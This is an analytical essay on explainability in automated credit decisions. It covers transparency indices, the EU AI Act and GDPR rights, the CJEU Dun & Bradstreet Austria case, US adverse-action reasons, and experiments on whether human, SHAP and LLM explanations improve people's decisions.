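| Factors | For which groups might it be less accurate? | Which of my circumstances lowered my score? |
| Metrics | How does the lender measure accuracy, and where is the cut-off? | What would have lifted me over the cut-off? |
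| Evaluation data | Which past loans did the lender test it on? | Was it right about the people most like me? |
| Training data | Which records did it learn from? | What did it learn from them about debt? |
| Quantitative analyses | How often is it wrong, overall and for each group? | Is it wrong about me? |
| Ethical considerations | What harms did the lender consider? | Has one of them happened to me? |
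| Caveats and recommendations | What has the lender not tested? | Does that matter in my case? |

In a model card, "factors" means the groups and conditions that may affect how well the model performs, but a refused applicant would probably take it to mean the reasons for the decision. A lender that lists self-employed people under "factors" is warning that its scores for them may be less accurate, not saying that self-employment counted against them.

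The questions in the middle column matter because an applicant who learns that the lender never tested its model on seasonal workers has a good argument for asking a person to reconsider the application. But the lender could complete all nine sections without running the model on this applicant's file.

### An index that rewards disclosure

Companies disclose more when they are scored on it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. For the second edition, in 2024, companies had to submit reports on their own practices. They made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58.

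In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But companies from the previous edition also did worse, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37.

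Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as its data, computing power and water use. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. No indicator's name refers to explaining an output. The closest is probably "Intermediate tokens", which presumably means the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. "System prompt", the standing instructions a developer gives a model, might also help someone understand a strange reply. A company could earn nearly all the points without being able to explain any of its model's outputs.

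That fits the incentive view, because researchers publicly score companies on disclosure and companies have published more to raise their scores. But the low scores count against the idea that companies can disclose with little effort or risk. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training. It did not do so in 2025, although it must have had the figures. Publishing such figures takes minutes, but it may help competitors or attract lawsuits. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

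A catalogue full of documentation tools doesn't mean that companies disclose much, because the templates are free and a company can leave awkward sections blank.

### What the AI Act requires

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and changed several of its dates. The table compares the amended duties, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), with two older laws, one of which is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

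| Duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Instructions, including help with interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027 for credit models |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with an AI system or see its content | Notice that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Authorities, companies that build on a general-purpose model, and the public | Technical documents and a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
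| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People affected by a fully automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | May 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused applicants | The specific main reasons | 1970s |

Article 50 requires only disclosure. It entitles a bank's customers to know that they are talking to a chatbot, but not why it gave a particular answer. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial. Those with systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

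Article 53 requires documents, including a public summary of training content that follows a template from the AI Office. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence do not have to provide the documents meant for authorities and other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Omnibus did not delay either article.

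Article 13 comes closest to creating a market for explainability tools. A company that sells a bank a credit model will have to supply instructions covering the model's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also cover the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and include information that helps the bank interpret the output. The requirements on purpose, accuracy and risks do not have that qualifier.

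The seller can't just declare that explanation doesn't apply, because the article also requires that the bank be able to interpret the output, and that requirement is unconditional. Article 14 also requires that the bank's overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A seller could cite a lack of good tools as a reason for providing little, which would be unfortunate if the tools were lacking because of low demand.

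Credit models count as high-risk, and Cobalt (2026), another law firm, includes them among the uses whose rules now start in December 2027. So the duties that took effect on schedule concern disclosure, while the one most likely to create demand for explanations has been delayed. But lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems as a group, including those for record-keeping and documentation, rather than singling out explanation.

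#### Whether the right to an explanation moved

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation's decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter but not the later chapter containing Article 86, so on the wording alone the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

A refused applicant may still not be able to use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until it redesigns its model after December 2027. The applicant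 could reply that lawmakers had an opportunity to move the date of Article 86 and did not.

Even when the article applies, it covers only cases where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR already provides that right for decisions made entirely by machine.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, she could not afford it. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which refers to her as CK.

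CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company had told her little beyond her score and the fact that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that what the company had told her wasn't enough for her to understand the score.

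The decision was final, but CK still got nothing. The city authorities in Vienna, who were responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the company had done its duty, although it had not provided any more information. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
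- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account. She had good reason to check it, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

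#### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025 the judges ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet this requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is short and clear enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

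By this standard, Open Weights Bank, the imaginary lender that published its whole neural network but sent a refusal with no explanation, would have broken the law if the decision was fully automated.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, one of the kinds that take the least work to check.

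Part of the judgment could support a weaker duty. In one paragraph, the judges say the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a list of inputs could meet that standard. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU adds that the person must understand how the system used those data. The press release isn't binding, but its version fits the rest of the ruling better.

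The word "actually" matters more because it makes faithfulness part of the legal duty. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. But the judges did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her other scores for comparison. Without them, a person in her position would have trouble checking alone whether the explanation was true.

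#### The answer on trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object that explanations reveal valuable models. Austrian law largely met this concern by generally denying people access to their information if access would endanger a trade secret.

The judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Protecting secrets may limit what the person receives, but it can't justify refusing to provide any information.

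This also partly addresses the problem of checking, since an authority that has the formula can compare it with the explanation. But someone would have to bring the case first. CK won in 2019 but waited more than five years to learn what the company owed her, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling. A company that expects such delays may find it cheaper to give a poor explanation and see whether anyone sues.

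### The American duty to give reasons

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for denying credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The duty to give accurate reasons has no exception for complex models. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders they could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned them against choosing the closest item on its sample list when the real reason was something else. An agency can withdraw guidance documents like these, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. FinRegLab's 2026 framework still treats it as a constraint on lenders that use machine learning.

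The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find its reasons for rejecting an applicant. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

As with SHAP's reference groups, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason. Scorecard Bank, the imaginary lender with the public points system, takes 124 points from the applicant for low income and 100 for high debt. The average applicant loses nothing on either, so compared with them, the applicant's main reason is income. If people who only just pass lose an average of 62 points for income and 23 for debt, the applicant is 62 points short of them on income and 77 short on debt, so the main reason becomes debt. The lender may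 use either method.

With two inputs, the letter would probably include both reasons and the choice would affect only their order, but with 20 inputs it could determine which reasons the applicant is given. According to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

### Whether duties to explain led to tools

If incentives explain the shortage, explanation tools should have appeared where the law required reasons, and in credit they did. American scoring companies have long supplied short codes giving the main reasons for each score, and lenders can use these codes to write the reasons in a refusal letter. In 2018, FICO released data for a contest in explainable machine learning, and Davis and colleagues later used that data.

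European law had an effect too. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations of automated decisions in a paper about the GDPR, which was about to take effect. They wanted to give people useful reasons for a decision without having to reveal how the system works internally. In 2025 the Court of Justice suggested much the same kind of explanation in CK's case.

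But the law isn't the only reason people build explanation tools. LIME's developers demonstrated it on posts about religion, which no law required anyone to explain. Morley and colleagues found plenty of such software in 2019, long before the AI Act. Researchers can build a library because the problem interests them or because they want to find mistakes in their own models. Incentives are a more convincing explanation for the lack of checklists and courses, which bring academics little credit and which companies usually produce only if a customer or regulator asks.

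Security tools do not fit the incentive view well. In July 2025, companies had strong commercial reasons to protect their systems, and the AI Act included a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, although the requirement had not yet taken effect. Yet security tools were about as uncommon in the OECD catalogue as explainability tools. Perhaps companies bought general security products that nobody listed as tools for trustworthy AI. If so, the catalogue could also be missing the explanation software that banks buy.

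A strict duty to give reasons can also reduce demand for explainability tools. A lender that has to give accurate reasons may keep its logistic regression instead of buying explanation software, because it can read the reasons directly from the model. Applicants would then get better explanations even though the catalogue would have fewer tools.

### Reasons that satisfy the law without matching the model

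A legal duty to give reasons creates demand for them, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true. In the United States, the commentary on Regulation B allows a lender that refuses credit to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time or how much it mattered. The lender must disclose the factors that actually affected the decision, but the applicant can't tell from the letter whether it has.

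The lender may not know the real reason either, because its explanation software may not accurately reflect the model. If the lender runs several explanation methods and they produce different reasons, it could choose the one easiest to defend. Dun & Bradstreet's account to CK shows that the mismatch between an explanation and the model can be large.

Stronger enforcement would change what lenders pay for. If the regulator only looks for missing reasons, a lender has no commercial motive to pay extra for software that gives accurate ones. If the regulator also takes a sample of refusals, changes the inputs the lender cited and reruns the model, software that gives inaccurate reasons becomes a legal risk. Lenders and vendors would then have an incentive to seek and produce evidence of faithfulness.

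## Whether explanations achieve what people want them for

A regulator can rerun a lender's model to check whether the stated reasons for a decision are true, but this does not show whether those reasons help anyone. A loan officer might read a faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision, and an applicant might still not know what to do next. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and record what those people do.

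Researchers seem to rarely test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test on people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. In many of the 128, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

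The real share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study", so it would probably have missed one of the field's largest experiments, whose abstract uses "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five tested their methods on users. Even at that rate, most explanation methods would have no evidence that they help people.

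### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the idea that people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can understand how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants could see its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

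In the first experiment, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't. They had the information to spot the mistake, but the extra numbers seem to have distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first.

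A lender could easily copy both remedies by flagging unusual applications and asking the loan officer for an opinion before showing the model's score. Neither remedy involves explaining the model. However, the participants were members of the public, and an experienced loan officer might be harder to distract.

Technical training does not reliably protect people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Some used SHAP plots and others used a readable type of model with its own plots. The researchers had planted six common problems, and the data scientists noticed 2.5 on average. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and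 wrote that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

The data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, those with the readable model answered questions about its plots more accurately than those with SHAP. Few in either group could accurately describe what the plots showed.

### Knowing when to trust the model

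A loan officer who always accepts the model's recommendation adds nothing to it, and one who overrules it at random makes the decisions worse. The accuracy of the officer and the model together is

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is how often the person decides correctly in those cases, and r is how often they decide correctly when the model is wrong. An explanation that helps people judge when to trust the model should raise a or r without lowering the other.

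Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as a person. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also got a LIME explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

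Across the tasks, explanations generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so a rose and r fell. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the model's answer in that task helped people when the answer was wrong, perhaps because most of the model's mistakes were obvious.

Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, too few to rule out a small benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 27 articles. In its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one, where 50% would mean no effect. A single experiment would need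 about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

The true effect of explanations may be smaller still. The estimate was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, and an effect of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

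### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in fluent prose, which might help people who can't make sense of a chart. The study asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw explanations followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong.

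In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's response. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used LSAT questions and visual puzzles, chosen so that the model was right on six out of ten. The table gives a and r for several groups in the two studies.

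| Task and help | Right when the model was right (a) | Right when the model was wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, answer only (Kim) | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Facts, answer and explanation (Kim) | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Facts, answer and sources (Kim) | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| LSAT, answer only (Cohen) | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, answer and explanation (Cohen) | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and explanation (Cohen) | 84.2% | 16.2% |
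| Puzzles, answer and probabilities (Cohen) | 75.8% | 37.5% |

Suppose the model in Kim's study had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way. By the formula, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 63% to 72%, but anyone who always copied the model would have scored 90%. In this example, the explanations help only by getting people to copy a good model more often, and a lender that wanted that could let the model decide without a loan officer.

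Sources and visible contradictions in an explanation both helped people resist wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. One contradictory explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't.

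The LSAT result is the most encouraging, because the explanations raised both a and r. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. That difference is large, although each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for r, which may be a copying error.

Explanations may have worked on the LSAT because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check the model's argument step by step. A loan officer can't check from an application whether the applicant will repay. In that respect, lending is more like predicting incomes, where Marusich and colleagues found no benefit.

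#### Results from medicine

Some of the better results come from medicine, where doctors can compare an explanation with the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,020 assessments by radiologists. Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI and by 7.2% compared with the model's diagnosis alone. A list comparing possible diagnoses worked less well. According to the Munich hospital LMU Klinikum (2026), the steps can help doctors see the model's assumptions and evaluate its advice.

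Two experiments on diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, had different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of 116 clinicians compared with AI advice alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them became less accurate.

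*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these compared doctors' performance before and after they received AI help, so some of the improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article in the trade publication AuntMinnie, describes a study of chest images in which better explanations led people to reject fewer correct suggestions but also to accept more wrong ones. Experts were less likely to accept the wrong ones.

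#### Trust without better judgement

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose only at the last stage. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested explanations with deliberate errors and found that people's trust mainly reflected whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even if its reasoning was faulty.

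*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends interfaces that make people check the AI's recommendation, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. This fits the apartment experiments, in which people corrected the model better after committing to their own estimates.

### Finding bias

Kaur and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how people might look for bias in a model. One participant noticed that widowed people had higher predicted incomes and thought this was correct "since they are more likely to inherit assets". Another worried that marital status mattered so much, and asked whether that meant approving loans for married people and not single people. This would be a serious problem in American lending, where the law forbids credit discrimination on the basis of marital status.

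For about half of the 197 participants, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few people in any group mentioned specific suspicions, and participants generally rated the model as ready to use. The researchers hadn't designed the model to discriminate, so this is only indirect evidence about finding bias, but it suggests that people can see a suspicious pattern in a plot and explain it away.

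That is a problem for a lender that finds unequal refusal rates in its records, because someone still has to judge whether the inputs behind those rates are legitimately related to repayment.

### Contesting a refusal

In nearly all these experiments, participants helped to make a decision, whereas a loan applicant has already received one and needs to know whether there are grounds to challenge it. A copy of the lender's data is enough to show that someone else's debt was recorded as the applicant's, but if the data are right and the model uses them badly, the applicant needs the reasons for the decision.

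The Austrian dispute over a phone contract is only one example, so it can't show whether giving people reasons generally helps them challenge decisions. Haag's meta-analysis can't show this either, because it measures how accurately people classify cases, not whether they bring justified appeals.

A convincing explanation could even discourage an appeal. Kim and colleagues asked people how likely they were to ask a follow-up question. The average was 65% after a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, but 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. A refused applicant has more reason to keep asking than someone answering a quiz question, but a lender that wanted fewer complaints might still find the effect useful.

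### Knowing what to change

To decide whether to pay off debt or wait for a pay rise, an applicant has to predict how each choice would affect the model's decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a similar skill by asking people to guess the formula's prediction for each apartment. People who saw the weights of the two-input formula did best, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none. Scorecard Bank, the imaginary lender with the public points system, would therefore probably help applicants by publishing a two-input system, but a longer scorecard might confuse them.

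Counterfactual explanations seem better suited to this purpose, but their effect in the meta-analysis was −0.02, which is practically zero. The studies behind that figure tested whether people classified cases more accurately, which isn't what an applicant wants from a statement like "with 15% less debt you would have passed". Haag cites Kuhl and colleagues (2023) as a sign that counterfactuals can help when people are exploring a system or learning how it behaves.

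People can also understand a model better without making different decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. Readers generally understood the model's reasoning much better, but were no more likely to agree with it. Such an explanation could make no practical difference to a loan officer, but an applicant who wants to plan may benefit from the understanding itself.

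### Whether tested performance is enough

If explanations do so little for decision-makers, a shortage of explainability tools may matter little. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked without the kind of understanding people demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks evidence that a treatment works can justify its use, while theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. He thinks AI developers should show that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

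Medical history supports his caution about mechanisms. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a known sign of danger. The explanation was plausible, but a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

A lender can't easily test a credit model, because it learns whether the people it approves repay their loans but not whether the people it refuses would have. The most direct way to find out would be to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants and accept the losses. Without such a test, the lender knows least about the accuracy of its refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to dispute.

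Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more general argument in 2018, writing about computer simulations, which can also involve too many steps for a person to follow. They held that scientists can trust a simulation's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program and comparing its results with real data, testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the track record of similar simulations, and expert knowledge.

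Evidence that a model is reliable gives a lender a reasonable basis for using it, but doesn't tell an applicant whether the model was right about them. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 people a year and knows that 95% of the refusals are correct. The process is reliable, but it still wrongly refuses 2,500 people a year, and the evidence of reliability doesn't show which applicants they are.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. The experiments support her on several points. A note about an unusual apartment helped people catch an error, links to sources helped them reject false answers, and on the beer reviews a confidence figure helped as much as an explanation. Her argument is weaker when an applicant wants to know what to change, because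 the obvious way to find out is to search for a change that reverses the decision, and that search produces a counterfactual explanation.

### Why applicants may be owed reasons anyway

Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a right to explanation from institutions that have power over people and that people can't easily avoid. She bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know an institution's rules to plan ahead, and how it applied those rules to hold it responsible for mistakes. The argument doesn't depend on explanations making decisions more accurate. It is about what institutions owe people, so it can also stand whether or not explicability counts as a separate moral principle and whatever the law currently requires.

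Even a perfectly accurate credit model would not satisfy this interest. The applicant with the score of 0.20 may really be likely to default, but they still have to decide whether to pay off debt, look for a better-paid job or give up on the loan. The comparison with aspirin also fails here, because a patient takes aspirin for their own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a lender refuses a loan mainly to protect itself.

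The objection that nobody has to borrow from a particular bank has some force when lenders use different methods, but much less when most of them buy scores from the same few companies. A harder problem is that the right would be worth little if people couldn't use the explanations. The experiments on tasks like a loan officer's don't show whether applicants can use them. On Vredenburgh's account, a letter that lists true reasons but doesn't help the applicant plan or appeal would not serve the interest behind the right.

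The table compares what the two sides could offer in the loan case.

| Purpose | What testing and disclosure can do | What reasons can add |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Measure error rates and flag unusual applications | Something to check, if the officer has the knowledge to check it |
| Calibrating trust | Show how confident the model is | A small benefit on average |
| Finding bias | Compare refusals and repayments between groups | Clues about which inputs are responsible |
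| Contesting a decision | Show the applicant their data and offer a human review | Grounds for appeal when the data are right but the model misuses them |
| Knowing what to change | Publish general lending criteria | A specific change that would have reversed the decision |

London, Durán and Formanek, and Krishnan make the stronger case on the first two purposes, where most of the evidence lies, while Vredenburgh's is stronger on the last two. Her argument supports giving people reasons, but that doesn't necessarily require building more explanation software. A lender with a readable model, of the kind Rudin recommends, could give reasons without such software.

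### How to measure "human-interpretable"

Researchers often call a method human-interpretable because its output is short, in plain language or on a chart, but none of these features guarantees that it will help people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour, not model builders' intuitions, should determine what counts as interpretable. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) similarly ask what an explanation has to enable people to understand and do.

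To be measurable, a claim that an explanation is human-interpretable has to specify who will read it, what they should be able to do afterwards, and what they would have had without it. The measure is then a difference:

benefit = success rate with the explanation − success rate with the output alone

For loan officers, success could mean approving applicants who would repay and refusing those who wouldn't, measured separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes officers follow the model more often could look helpful. A second comparison group should see the model's confidence instead of an explanation, since confidence is easier to provide.

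Explanations for applicants need a different test. Researchers could show people a refused application, ask which of several changes the applicant could realistically make would get it approved, and run the model to check their answers. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could put errors in half of the files and compare how often people appeal with and without an error. If each person answered one question, detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take about 385 people in each group, which a university or a large bank could manage.

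Asking people whether they understood an explanation is easier than running such tests but can't replace them, as the overconfident data scientists show. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies variously measure task performance, calibration of trust, and self-reported understanding and trust. It cites a survey that attributes the studies' inconsistent results mainly to differences in method. A result also holds only for the kind of people who took part. A page of SHAP values that helps a bank's developers may not help its customers, so a developer who calls the page human-interpretable should specify who can interpret it.
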